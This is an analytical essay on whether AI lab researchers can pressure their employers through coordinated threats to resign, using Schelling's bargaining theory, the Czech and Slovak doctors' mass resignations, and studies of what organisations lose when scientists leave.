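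Both could be right, because a field can have thousands of competent researchers and only a few dozen whom a lab would be very reluctant to lose. In that case, the number of signatures on a petition is a poor measure of how serious a threat it poses. Alex Turner reasoned the same way at Google in 2026.

The premise that researchers are slow to replace holds for the field as a whole, but not necessarily for a single employer. A doctorate in machine learning takes about four years in Britain and six in the United States, so the field cannot train many new researchers quickly. But a lab that loses ten people can offer more money to researchers at other labs instead of waiting for students to graduate. The shortage makes this expensive and lets the people who left find work easily, but the lab may be back at full strength within a year.

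Belfield expected the supply of researchers to grow. The British government was funding 1,000 doctoral places, computing enrolments were rising in North America, and many people were learning from online courses. All else equal, that growth would weaken employees' bargaining power. But demand might rise just as fast if more data and cheaper computing opened up new uses for machine learning, and Belfield did not predict which effect would be larger.

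### Norms about weapons and norms about speed

Belfield used the political science concept of an epistemic community to explain why researchers might act together. An epistemic community is a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about how their subject works and what ought to be done. Standard examples include the nuclear scientists and strategists who influenced the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Such groups tend to be persuasive when the issue is new and uncertain, and when they have access to decision-makers and respected data, get involved early, and are more united than their opponents. Belfield thought that AI researchers were well placed on all these counts, but that their influence would probably shrink as the debate became more settled and more political.

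AI researchers in 2020 had a lot in common. They went to the same few conferences, posted their papers on the same free websites, and had together boycotted a new journal that charged for access. In a 2015 open letter, some 4,500 AI and robotics researchers had also taken a public position on weapons that select and kill targets without human control.

The clearest joint threat came in April 2018, when 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a leading South Korean technical university. They believed one of its centres was working on autonomous weapons with Hanwha Systems, an arms company, and pledged to refuse all collaboration with any part of the university. KAIST soon clarified that it would not work on such weapons.

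The boycott had most of what the Maven petition lacked. The signatories had committed themselves as a group to a specific penalty, and the university could avoid it by meeting a specific demand. But they did not work at KAIST, so none of them risked a salary. If the university had never meant to build autonomous weapons, it gave up nothing by saying so. The episode is decent evidence that 50 respected researchers can agree on a penalty and get a quick answer, but much weaker evidence that they would give up their own jobs or that an employer would abandon something it badly wanted.

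Researchers' agreement about weapons also did not extend to how fast AI should be developed. More than 8,000 people signed another 2015 letter, which called for AI to be safe and beneficial, but a researcher could sign it and keep training larger models with a clear conscience. In 2022 the user lc argued on LessWrong, a forum with many readers who worry about AI risk, for persuading researchers at the leading labs to stop. In the discussion of *a strategy like "get existing top AGI researchers to stop"*, one commenter warned that most capabilities researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI did not think alignment was very important, and that telling them they were hastening everyone's death would not go well.

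There was at least one precedent for scientists restraining their own research. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists early work on recombinant DNA (genes spliced together from different organisms) among the technologies that people have deliberately held back. The researchers organised a moratorium and then agreed to rule out certain experiments, which shows that shared norms can cover research itself as well as its uses. But those biologists worked mostly at universities, whereas an AI researcher who wanted a similar pause would have to persuade an employer that was competing to build the next model.

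The argument also assumes that employees are more cautious than their managers. Brookings' *Researchers united*, a later version of the case for paying attention to lab employees, gives some reasons why they might be: they have less pride invested in past decisions, less incentive to maximise the share price, and more contact with critics. The assumption seems plausible for safety staff but less obvious for capabilities staff. Many of the latter joined a lab to build the most advanced systems as soon as possible, and some may find management too slow.

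Friendships between safety staff and other AI researchers could help or hinder a joint threat. An August episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) compared AI safety to a world in which Greenpeace and Exxon belonged to one "fossil fuel community" and went to the same parties. It noted that two of the biggest safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI. It is easier to ask a friend than a stranger to join a threat. But Grace reports the objection that campaigning for slower progress would betray those friends, whose goodwill helps to get safety taken seriously inside the labs. On this view, safety staff would risk losing the influence they already had.

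Belfield thought the community's cohesion might either strengthen or weaken. Newcomers who had not spent years at the same small conferences might feel less attached to its norms, while university courses on AI ethics might make them more willing to object. So far the pessimistic forecast seems more accurate. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, accepts Belfield's explanation of the early successes but observes that resistance among AI workers seems to have declined in recent years.

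### Whether enough of them would leave

The main numerical evidence that researchers would leave was a small 2019 survey of British tech workers by the think tank Doteveryone. Belfield reports that 16% of those working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all tech workers.

If the figures are right, people in AI were about three times as likely as other tech workers to have quit on principle. But they left different companies at different times, and losing 16% of its researchers in one week would affect a lab very differently. The survey also counts people who had already left, so it doesn't show whether any of them had first offered to stay in return for a change, or how their employers would have responded.

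People who worry about AI before they join a lab may also worry less after a few years there. One expert consulted by 80,000 Hours had noticed that people at labs tend to believe, or come to believe, that alignment will be fairly easy, and suspected that motivated reasoning and the wish to fit in were a large part of the reason. Another imagined somebody who joins OpenAI or DeepMind to gain skills, makes friends there, and ends up thinking the danger is overblown, without ever hearing an argument that would have convinced them at the start. This expert suggested keeping some friends who are still worried.

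This is a serious problem for the theory, because employees gain influence as they become senior and hard to replace, which takes years. By the time they could make a powerful threat, they might no longer want to. A third expert advised employees to spend at least 95% of their working time on doing the job well, because criticism carries more weight from a high performer, and to avoid becoming financially or psychologically unable to switch jobs. In effect, this advice would preserve their ability to threaten resignation.

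Other critics thought that departures would do harm if they happened. One LessWrong commenter warned of selective attrition across the field, and said the work might move from DeepMind to a company such as Meta, whose researchers, the commenter supposed for the sake of argument, did not care about alignment at all. lc replied that DeepMind's more careful researchers were probably not restraining their colleagues much if they were publishing capabilities research themselves. lc did not want anyone who was really working on alignment to leave, and thought that researchers who became worried but stayed could still push their labs towards safety.

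Selective attrition is a stronger objection to a campaign to get people to quit than to a threat, which may succeed without anyone leaving. But the forum debate was mostly about whether concerned people should take jobs at labs or persuade others to quit, and it paid little attention to using the threat of leaving to bargain. Grace came closest, proposing to help researchers who thought their work might kill everyone to organise "coordinated action on not doing it". This was one item in a list of ways to slow AI down, and Grace did not say who would make the demand or how many would have to join.

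### Whether managers would have to bargain

The argument that scarce, principled researchers can make managers bargain relies on a model of AI politics that the governance scholar Jade Leung presented in a 2018 talk, *Analyzing AI Actors*. As Belfield uses it, employees, managers and governments each have their own incentives, resources and constraints, and outcomes result from bargaining between them. The Future of Life Institute's *Governing AI* (2018) described Leung's argument that private firms were the only prominent actors openly trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work). If so, the employees of a few companies were closer to the important decisions than most officials were.

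Others doubted that employees could do much alone. Peter Cihon, Jonas Schuett and Seth Baum, in *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (2021), treated workers as one of many groups that can influence a company, along with managers, investors, the press and governments. They used Maven as one of their cases and concluded that such groups achieve most when they work together. Google's concessions are therefore weaker evidence that scarce researchers have power, because employees in 2018 also had reporters and outside academics on their side.

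In *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (2021), Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya and JS Tan studied a decade of protests and found that workers claimed a say on the grounds that they were subject to the systems themselves, had a right to control what their labour produced, and had close knowledge of how the systems worked. The claim to knowledge suits safety staff especially well. But these are all reasons why managers ought to listen, and a manager unmoved by them will give way only if ignoring the staff would hurt the company.

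In an appendix, Belfield went further and treated employees as veto players, the political scientist George Tsebelis's term for people or groups whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. Change is harder when there are more veto players, when they want different things, and when each group is united. Belfield applied this to autonomous weapons. The American government and some company managers wanted work on these weapons to become widespread among AI companies, most of which did not yet do it. They seem to have thought that only the two of them had to agree, and then met refusal from a fairly united group of employees.

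The analysis describes 2018 well, but its argument is largely circular. No law or company rule required the employees' consent, so they had a veto only if the work could not go ahead without them. Saying they had a veto therefore assumes they were too scarce to replace, which is what the analysis needs to show. Google's classified agreement with the Pentagon in 2026 went ahead despite employees' objections.

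A veto also protects the status quo. That helped Google employees in 2018, because the company had done little military AI work and they wanted to keep it that way. But AI labs normally keep training and releasing larger models. Staff who want to stop that are asking for a change, and management can refuse by carrying on as before.

This is part of a broader objection that the Google successes were about military contracts and workplace conduct, and may not carry over to the pace or safety of model development. The examples Belfield lists under "ethics and safety" support this objection. They are open letters, statements of principle, new research centres and advice to governments, and in none of them did employees make a company delay a model or test it for longer. Stopping model development would also be a larger concession than dropping a $15 million contract or a rule about arbitration,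 because an AI lab would be giving up its main product and the reason it hired the researchers.

Managers can also defend a refusal by pointing to less careful competitors, as Anthropic did when it loosened its policy in 2026. *Unions for AI safety*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a union that would bargain with several labs at once for a pause or a slower pace. An agreement would remove each lab's fear of losing ground to the others that joined, but not to labs outside it. The union would also require researchers at rival companies to organise together, when they had not yet managed to organise within a single company.

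The objection is weaker against smaller demands. A lab might agree to another month of testing, or give its safety team the right to see results before a release, to keep twenty people it could not easily replace, even if it would accept losing them all rather than stop training.

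## When a threat to resign changes a company's decision

A lab facing such a demand has to weigh what it gains by going ahead against what the departures would cost. Suppose the company gains B by doing whatever the staff object to. If k people leave over it, the company loses L(k), which covers delayed models, recruitment and anything else their absence costs. Managers can't be sure that anyone will leave, so they also have to guess a probability, p. They do better to give way when

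p × L(k) > B

or in words, when the loss they expect from refusing is larger than the gain. The table uses invented figures.

| Who threatens to leave, and over what | Company's gain from going ahead (B) | Loss if they go (L) | Company gives way if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 safety researchers, over a release | $2 billion | $0.1 billion | Never gives way |
| 200 people from all teams, over a release | $2 billion | $5 billion | 0.4 |
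| The same 200, once AI systems can do most of their work | $2 billion | $1.5 billion | Never gives way |
| 20 safety researchers, over a month of extra testing | $0.05 billion | $0.1 billion | 0.5 |

The 20 safety researchers can't stop the release even if managers are certain that they will go, but they might win the extra month. The 200 can stop it even if managers have some doubts that they mean it. Once AI can do most of their work, the 200 can't stop the release however sincere they are. That may happen fairly soon. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the commentator Zvi, reprints a July 2026 statement in which 1,224 lab employees wrote that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". Employees who agree have a reason not to put off a threat for years. How much a lab would lose from resignations today is a separate and difficult question.

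In the model, the 200 either all leave or all stay, which may overstate the threat. If each person decides separately, with an even chance of leaving, managers can expect to lose about 100 people. If the remaining staff could cover for them at a cost of $1 billion, the company would refuse. But if the same 200 people had to leave or stay together, an even chance of losing them all would mean an expected loss of $2.5 billion, and the company would give way. Acting together therefore adds pressure whenever losing 200 people is more than twice as bad as losing 100.

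### Why managers may not believe it

Suppose the managers refuse and release the model. Each of the 200 then has to decide whether to leave. Leaving can't undo the release, and it means giving up pay, probably some shares, and any influence over the next decision. Anyone who threatened to leave only to stop the release no longer has a reason to leave.

The managers can work this out before they answer. If they expect everyone to stay after a refusal, they will put p close to zero, and it makes no difference whether L is $5 billion or $50 billion. Game theorists call this backward induction, which means working out what the last person to choose would want to do at that point, then working back to the earlier choices.

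The argument is sound if employees care only about changing the decision, but some care about other things. The researchers who left Google DeepMind in 2026 over the classified Pentagon agreement had little hope of reversing it, but they didn't want to work for a company that had made such an agreement. If they had warned managers that they would leave, the warning would have been true.

The economist Thomas Schelling would have called that a warning. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he used the word for telling someone you will do what you would have good reason to do anyway, such as calling the police about a trespasser. A threat, in this sense, means saying you will do something you would rather not do when the time comes. Saying you will shoot the trespasser is normally a threat.

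An employee who would really resign may sign the same letter as one who wouldn't. Suppose that leaving would cost each of them $3 million (another invented figure). The first would feel so bad about staying that they would give up $4 million to leave, while the second would feel uncomfortable enough to give up only $1 million. The first is giving a warning, and the second is making a threat that they would rather not carry out. Managers can't easily tell the two apart, so even the employee who would leave has to find some way to prove it.

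### Making a threat believable

Schelling's solution was for people to limit their own ability to back down. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The buyer can't prove that $16,000 is the limit just by saying so, but could make an enforceable bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if they pay more. Any higher price would then cost the buyer over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to them. A seller who knows about the bet can take the $16,000 or lose the sale.

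The bet works because it changes what the buyer will later want to do, and the seller can see that it does. The penalty also has to exceed what the person would gain by backing down. In the example above, the employee who would feel only $1 million's worth of discomfort is $2 million better off staying, so a promise to resign won't make them leave if breaking it would cause them only half a million dollars' worth of embarrassment.

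A threat to resign can succeed even if leaving would hurt the employee more than the company. Schelling rejected the idea that a threat must hurt its target more than the person making it, as did the political scientist Branislav Slantchev in his lecture notes *National Security Strategy* (2014). A researcher may lose half their wealth by resigning while the company loses a tiny fraction of its own. The threat can still work if managers believe it and the company would lose more from the resignation than it would gain by refusing the researcher's demand.

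A job offer makes leaving easier, and can turn a threat to resign into a credible warning. In early 2011, when thousands of Czech hospital doctors were resigning over pay and conditions, the BBC's *Czech doctors go for broke* described one, Dr Papp, who had savings for a month or two and was already applying to firms that placed doctors in Ireland and Britain. A health minister would find it hard to argue that Dr Papp was bluffing. But an employer may suspect that someone with another job lined up plans to leave whatever happens.

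A public promise to resign is embarrassing to break, especially in a small field where future colleagues will remember it. But publicity also makes it harder for the company to give way, because everyone will see that it did so under pressure. Schelling recommended helping an opponent find an excuse for conceding. Staff could perhaps write to the board privately first and say when they will publish the letter. The board could change its mind before then and present the change as its own idea.

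Employees are less able to rely on a reputation for carrying out threats. Schelling pointed out that an insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private driver, because it will have other accidents to settle and needs people to believe it next time. A union can also strike again, but a person who resigns won't have another dispute with the same employer, so any benefit from carrying out the threat goes to the colleagues who stay or to the person's own standing at the next lab. The company will be dealing with its staff for years. If managers think that giving way now will bring further demands costing $1 billion, they should add that to B, and the 200 employees in the example then need a p above 0.6 instead of 0.4.

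### Notice signed in advance

The Czech doctors handed in their notice rather than only promising to leave. In March 2010 their union asked them to be ready to quit by the end of the year. By 20 December, 3,513 doctors at 78 hospitals had given notice, according to Eurofound's *Hospital doctors' resignation campaign* (2011). The total later passed 3,800, and the resignations were due to take effect on 1 March 2011.

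These doctors had already handed in their resignations, the final step that backward induction suggests people won't take, while the government still had time to respond. They would leave if neither side did anything more. They could still change their minds, since an employer who is short of doctors will usually be glad to take one back. Leoš Heger, the health minister, was counting on this: "Doctors will not simply leave, and if so, they will come back". He also said that if all of them did go, hospitals would work as they do in the low season. Radio Prague's *Government determined to ride out the storm in the health sector* reported that some officials even expected the resignations to help them reorganise the hospitals.

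In the model's terms, the government was saying that p was low and that L was small or possibly negative. It settled in mid-February. The doctors agreed to withdraw their notices in return for 2 billion crowns (about €80 million) for salaries, according to Aktualne.cz's *Czech health care crisis over, doctors promised EUR80mil* (2011). An employer's public confidence is poor evidence of what it will do, since Heger may have been bluffing in December or may have changed his mind as March approached.

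Slovak doctors used the same method later in 2011. More than 2,000 of the country's 6,500 hospital doctors first gave signed resignation notices to their union, which planned to submit them together (The Slovak Spectator, 2011). They wanted higher pay, better funding and an end to a plan to turn hospitals into joint-stock companies. Eurofound's *Doctors end strike alert in protracted hospital crisis* (2012) puts the eventual number at 2,411, many of them from anaesthetists, whose absence would seriously disrupt operations. A hospital can lose a few doctors from every department more easily than nearly all its anaesthetists.

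This time many doctors did leave. The Slovak Spectator reported more than 1,200 departures, while Feinmann (2012), in *Slovakian doctors promise further action to secure affordable healthcare*, reported 1,600, including seven in ten surgeons and anaesthetists. The government then agreed to abandon the hospital plan and promised the doctors their jobs back. The political situation also helped them, since the government had lost a confidence vote in October and the president had already put the plan on hold.

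The Slovak case shows that leaving can still change a decision if the employer can reverse the decision and the staff can return. A mass resignation then works rather like a strike. After its researchers had left, an AI lab could cancel a military contract or take a model off the market, but it could not recall a model that people had already downloaded.

Neither country's doctors closely resemble AI researchers. Hospitals can't leave patients without care for long, and a Czech doctor could expect to earn more abroad, whereas a researcher may have to give up very valuable shares. The doctors were also asking mostly for money, and €80 million was a fairly small sum for a government. Still, their example shows that thousands of skilled people can commit to leaving before they know how their employer will respond.

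### Defining a red line

Staff also have to say what would make them leave. Conditions like "if the company releases an unsafe model" or "if it starts racing its competitors", which many people would suggest first, are easy to agree with but very hard to enforce.

Schelling's explanation is that once the company has crossed the line, neither side wants the staff to carry out the threat, so both have a reason to decide that the company didn't quite cross it. If managers can see this coming, a vague threat won't worry them much. Schelling advised attaching a threat to visible acts and leaving as little as possible to judgment, even if that makes the line a bit arbitrary. For example, a law can punish people for carrying weapons when the real concern is that they might use them. Staff at a lab could promise to leave if the company releases a model less than 14 days after the board receives the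 outside testers' report, since everyone can count the days.

A company can also keep to the letter of a red line while defeating its purpose, as governments do to each other. Daniel Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, collected every case since 1918 in which a state simply seized a piece of territory, and found that two-thirds involved a grey area, such as an ambiguous border or an awkwardly placed island. Most borders aren't ambiguous, so this suggests that states look for places where a rival's red line is unclear. Managers who want to release a model have a similar incentive to look for ambiguities in their staff's red lines.

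Employees could easily disagree about whether a company had crossed the red lines in the 2026 dispute with the Pentagon. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported a memo in which OpenAI's chief executive ruled out mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons. Suppose a model picks out targets and an officer approves each one after a few seconds. One employee would call that an autonomous weapon, while another would say that a human is in charge. At Google, which has no veto over the Pentagon's lawful uses of its models, an employee with the same red lines might never find out whether anyone had crossed them.

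Disagreement among the staff can ruin a threat even if everyone is sincere. Hadfield and Weingast, in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, study how ordinary people can punish wrongdoing together without a central authority, such as by refusing to deal with the offender. They conclude that people need a clear, shared standard for what deserves punishment, because otherwise they won't act at the same time. Suppose only 80 of the 200 employees think the company has crossed the line, and the loss is proportional to the number who leave. L then falls from $5 billion to $2 billion, which is no more than the company gains by going ahead. Managers can therefore defeat the threat by convincing 120 employees, rather than all 200, that the release is fine.

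In *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, the economist Roger Myerson (2018) warns that if you state your conditions too precisely, the other side may find a way to meet them that is just as bad for you. A lab could, for example, wait the full 14 days without anybody reading the testers' report. Myerson would rather state general principles and rely on independent observers to judge whether each side has kept its word. That is good advice for a country, whose government can decide for everyone whether a rival has crossed the line, but two hundred employees have to reach the same verdict separately, so they need precision more. They could set a specific trigger for obvious breaches and name an outsider to rule on the rest, though the outsider would need access to facts that the company may refuse to give.

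Timing makes it even harder to decide what should trigger a collective resignation. People will give up a lot only over something serious, but by the time a lab has done something that serious, it may be too late for their leaving to help.

### Promising to stay

So far the model has assumed that everyone stays if the company gives way. Managers may doubt it. Let q be the probability that the staff leave even if they get what they asked for. Refusing then costs the company p × L(k) on average, and giving way costs it q × L(k) as well as the B it gives up. It should give way only when

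(p − q) × L(k) > B

Myerson makes the same point about deterrence between countries, where a threat of punishment is useless against a country that expects to be punished anyway. In the example of the 200 employees, suppose their resignation would cost the company $5 billion and the release is worth $2 billion. If the probability that they resign is 0.6 after a release (p) and zero without one (q), the threat adds $3 billion to the expected cost of releasing, and the company gives in. If q is 0.3, the threat adds only $1.5 billion, and the company goes ahead with the release.

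Some things that make staff more likely to resign if the company refuses their demand also make them more likely to resign even if it complies. A job offer has this effect, as does an angry letter saying that the signatories have lost all trust in the leadership. Managers who read the letter may conclude that they will lose these people sooner or later and might as well release the model first. They may also expect another demand as soon as they meet this one. Staff can reassure them by writing resignation notices that lapse automatically once the company complies, and by promising not to raise the same issue again for, say, a year.

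If staff give up the threat entirely, they have to trust the company to keep its side of the deal. The Czech agreement included a 10% pay rise for 2012, but the government offered 6.25%. Heger said the memorandum could be read literally or, more importantly, as an agreement that increases should start. The doctors, who had long since withdrawn their notices, began a new campaign called "We're staying, keep your promises!", according to Eurofound's *Medical unions pledge to continue protest over pay* (2012). When more than 3,300 Slovak doctors withdrew their notices in December 2024, their union said their return was conditional and gave the government until the end of February to keep its promises (TASR's *LOZ* (2024)).

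Schelling suggested dividing a large bargain into small steps, so that neither side has to trust the other with much at once. A lab could give outside testers access in the first week and delay the release in the second, while the staff postpone their resignations after each step and withdraw them only after the last.

A threat of joint resignation has a good chance of changing a lab's decision if:

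1. Losing these particular people would cost the company more than giving way, including the cost of encouraging later demands.
2. Managers believe that enough of them would go after a refusal, because they would want to or because they have made it hard to back down.
3. The demand names something the company can do or not do, and the staff would agree on whether it had done it.
4. The staff make the demand while the company can still change course.
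5. Managers believe that the staff will stay if they get what they asked for.
6. The staff can find out whether the company has kept its word, and can threaten to leave again if it hasn't.

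## What an AI lab loses when researchers leave

The 200 people in the invented example could stop a release because losing them would cost their lab $5 billion. Nobody knows the figure for a real lab, including its managers. They could base a guess on how many people they have, what rivals would pay to hire them, and what happened to other organisations that lost good researchers.

The leading labs are quite small. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), a forecast from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, puts each lab's workforce in the single-digit thousands. Many of those people sell the models, serve customers or run the offices, so there are even fewer researchers.

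Counts of safety staff are rarer and older. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people there had once worked on the safety of very advanced AI, and about 16 were left. His count leaves out people who work on everyday misuse of the company's products. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 people worldwide did technical work on AI safety, including those at universities and charities. Even if half of them worked at the three leading labs, that half would probably be only a few percent of the labs' staff.

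### Pay at the top of the market

Part of the cost of losing researchers is paying everyone else more to stay. Pay rose sharply in 2025, when Meta tried to catch up with the leading labs by hiring their researchers. In June, Sam Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, accepted about $250 million over four years from Meta after turning down half as much. Meta also spent $14.3 billion on a 49% stake in Scale AI, which supplies training data, and hired its chief executive to run a new AI lab. The Verge reported that OpenAI gave special bonuses to about 1,000 of its employees, some worth millions.

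The best researchers were still in "extraordinarily short supply" in October 2026, according to *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026). There is little sign that top pay fell during the year, though shares in other labs became a bigger attraction. DeepMind employees told Beatrice Nolan that colleagues were moving to labs that had not yet gone public, hoping their shares would make them very rich (*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, 2026). Google responded with large retention bonuses and extra shares for some staff.

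Only a few people can command pay of hundreds of millions of dollars, and most of them work on capabilities. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, one of the most senior safety jobs in the industry, at $555,000 a year plus shares.

These figures are bids, so they don't measure how hard each person is to replace. Meta's offer to Deitke shows roughly what Meta thought it would gain by hiring him. An employer's loss when someone leaves depends on the gap between that person and the best available replacement. If a researcher earns $10 million a year, does work worth $30 million, and has an equally good successor who wants the same salary, the lab loses only the months it takes to make the switch. If the best successor does work worth $12 million for the same pay, the lab loses $18 million every year.

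Top researchers are also expensive because they work with expensive computing equipment. At a lab that spends $20 billion a year on computing (an invented but realistic figure), a researcher who makes that computing 1% more efficient saves $200 million. But the lab keeps the improvement when the researcher leaves. A rival may offer the researcher a lot of money to learn about it, and that offer would partly reflect work the old employer already has.

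Google's deal to bring back Noam Shazeer, one of the best-known AI researchers, shows why it is hard to judge a researcher's value from the price of a deal. Shazeer had left to co-found a chatbot start-up, Character.ai, and returned in 2024 when Google licensed its technology for a reported $2.7 billion. *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he left again in June 2026, this time for OpenAI. Google paid for technology as well as people, so we can't tell how much of the money was for Shazeer, and the deal kept him for only about two years.

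Share prices aren't a much better guide. Days after Shazeer's announcement, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for DeepMind's work on predicting protein shapes, said he was going to Anthropic. Google's shares fell more than 5% the following Monday, a drop Kahn attributes to the two departures. Google is worth trillions of dollars, so the drop came to at least $100 billion, far more than anyone could plausibly expect two researchers to earn for it. Markets were falling around the world that week, and investors may also have taken the news as a sign that Google was losing the AI race for other reasons.

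### Studies of organisations that lost scientists

People often leave an organisation because it is already in trouble, so a decline after they leave doesn't prove that their departure caused it. Economists have avoided this problem by studying departures unrelated to how well the work was going, such as deaths and political purges.

*Superstar Extinction* (2010), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang, compared the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died early and unexpectedly with the co-authors of similar stars who lived. After a star died, the co-authors published 5 to 8% less, adjusted for quality, and they did not recover. The drop was larger for co-authors who worked on similar topics, while working in the same place made little difference. This suggests that losing the star's ideas hurt their work more than losing any day-to-day help.

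Fabian Waldinger's *Peer Effects in Science* (2012) examined a much larger loss of researchers. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scholars from German universities, including roughly one in seven physicists and chemists and nearly one in five mathematicians. Some departments lost many people and others lost nobody, so Waldinger could compare the scientists who remained in each. Those in the depleted departments were about as productive as before, even where the dismissed colleagues had been outstanding.

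Xavier Jaravel, Neviana Petkova and Alex Bell studied more ordinary inventors in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (2018), using American tax and patent records to follow people whose co-inventor had died young. Eight years later, the survivors earned 4% less than similar inventors who had not lost a co-inventor, and their patent output, weighted by citations from later patents, was 15% lower. The declines were mostly in close-knit teams, and a death did not seem to disrupt the rest of the firm much.

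These results conflict less than they seem. Waldinger measured how departures affected colleagues in the same department, while the others measured how they affected people who had worked on the same projects. In an earlier version of the paper, Waldinger also looked at co-authors and found that losing one reduced a senior scientist's output by about an eighth in physics and a sixth in chemistry. The harm apparently spreads through joint work, and German professors in the 1930s could do much of their work without their department colleagues.

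An AI lab is more like the inventors' teams. Hundreds of people contribute to the same model, and somebody who has spent two years on the software for a training run knows things about it that nobody has written down. As a rough calculation, suppose a lab loses 20 researchers from different teams, each with ten close collaborators and no overlap between them. If each collaborator becomes 15% less productive, the lab loses the work of 20 people directly and the equivalent of another 30 indirectly. If the 20 had all belonged to one team, fewer collaborators would be affected, but the lab might have nobody who could do that team's job, as happened to Slovak hospitals when the anaesthetists left.

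None of the three studies counts the lost work of the person who left. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2016) does, because it measured the output of whole departments. It compared the effects of the dismissals with those of Allied bombing. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the effect lasted for decades, partly because the departments hired weaker successors. Losing 10% of its buildings and equipment reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered. This fits the theory that losing scarce people harms an organisation most. But a lab today may find it easier to replace people, because it can hire from all over the world, whereas these departments had to recruit physicists in a dictatorship at war.

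Timing matters more for a lab than for a university. A lab might care a great deal about a two-month delay if a competitor is about to release a better model, even if a loss of 5 to 8% a year sounds small. Shazeer and Jumper could also take ideas to a rival, which a scientist who has died can't do.

Losing a dominant researcher can have benefits. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin found that after a star scientist died, scientists who had never worked with the star published more in that field, and an unusual share of their papers became highly cited. A lab that has followed one person's approach for years might also find better options after that person leaves, though it would be risky for managers to count on that.

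### What Google did when Jeff Dean left

On 5 August 2026 Google announced that Demis Hassabis would hand over the daily running of DeepMind to its technology chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu. Jeff Dean left the same day to found Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind shakeup*, points out that Dean and Vinyals were technical co-leads of Gemini, and that they left on the day Google named the person who would build Gemini 4. Shazeer, another co-lead, had already left, so Google had lost three leaders of its most important AI project in about seven weeks.

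These departures may not be the main cause of Gemini's troubles. Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines by August, but most of those delays came before Dean left. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the real cause was the company's failure to prioritize coding abilities the previous summer. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* quotes sources who partly blamed low morale. Some people were leaving because Google was behind, which makes it hard to tell how much their leaving hurt the company. Economists studied deaths instead to avoid this problem.

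Google recovered quickly, at least on public rankings. By late October a version of Gemini 4 had taken first place on an index of models' abilities, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Google had said in the summer that it was already training Gemini 4, so the people who left may have contributed to it, and any harm from losing them might only appear in a later model. Still, the ranking would probably reassure a manager at another lab who was deciding how much to fear a few senior resignations.

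When Pichai could not persuade the four founders of Discovery Loop to stay, Google agreed to invest in the company and supply its computing. *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026) lists Alphabet among the investors who together put in $1.2 billion. Google gets a share of any profits and a large cloud customer. It also stays on good terms with founders it might want to rehire, as it once rehired Shazeer.

The company can recover part of its loss by doing business with the researchers who leave, which makes a threat to leave somewhat weaker. This is easiest when they start something new and need money and computing power. The company could recover much less if 20 researchers joined Anthropic together or left AI altogether on principle.

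Discovery Loop's hiring shows how a lab might replace researchers who leave. Dean writes that thousands of people applied within 24 hours of the launch and that the founders interviewed more than 400 in person. By December the company had a team of 43. A famous lab is unlikely to run short of applicants, but apparently only about one in ten of the people the founders met was both good enough, in their view, and willing to join.

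Meta's experience suggests that a company willing to spend billions could assemble a competitive team in a little over a year. Its models disappointed in the spring of 2025, before the hiring campaign. In August 2026 Micah Hill-Smith, who runs Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that Meta was among the companies whose models were ahead of the strongest one Google had released by then. A delay that long would make a mass resignation hurt badly, but a determined management could decide to endure it.

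### When a lab would miss its safety staff

How much a lab loses when safety staff leave depends a great deal on what its rules require when nobody does their job. An empty testing team delays a release if the lab must finish a test first, but makes the release easier if it goes ahead unless somebody objects.

New laws go a little way towards requiring labs to finish testing their models. California's 2025 law on frontier AI makes the largest developers publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks when they release a new frontier model. The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. A lab whose testers all resigned a month before a release would struggle to do these assessments properly.

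But neither law specifies how many people must do the work or requires the lab to employ them. Managers could hire an outside testing company, or move some capabilities staff across and accept a worse report. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, far less than the value of a major release, while the European Union can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Safety testers who left together could probably delay a release by weeks or perhaps a few months. That might be enough to win a demand for more testing, since refusing would delay the release about as long as agreeing.

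Resignations might also put off customers, such as a bank or hospital that is about to rely on a model and reads that the people who tested it resigned over the results. This should worry a lab most if it sells itself as more careful than its competitors, and it depends on the staff being able to explain publicly why they left.

Capabilities staff may also care about safety. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to retain top researchers. If so, the resignation of 20 safety researchers could matter to managers because 200 other people might start looking for jobs. This is only one anonymous investor's opinion, though, and there are limits to what labs will tolerate to keep staff. OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information the day before Curi's article appeared.

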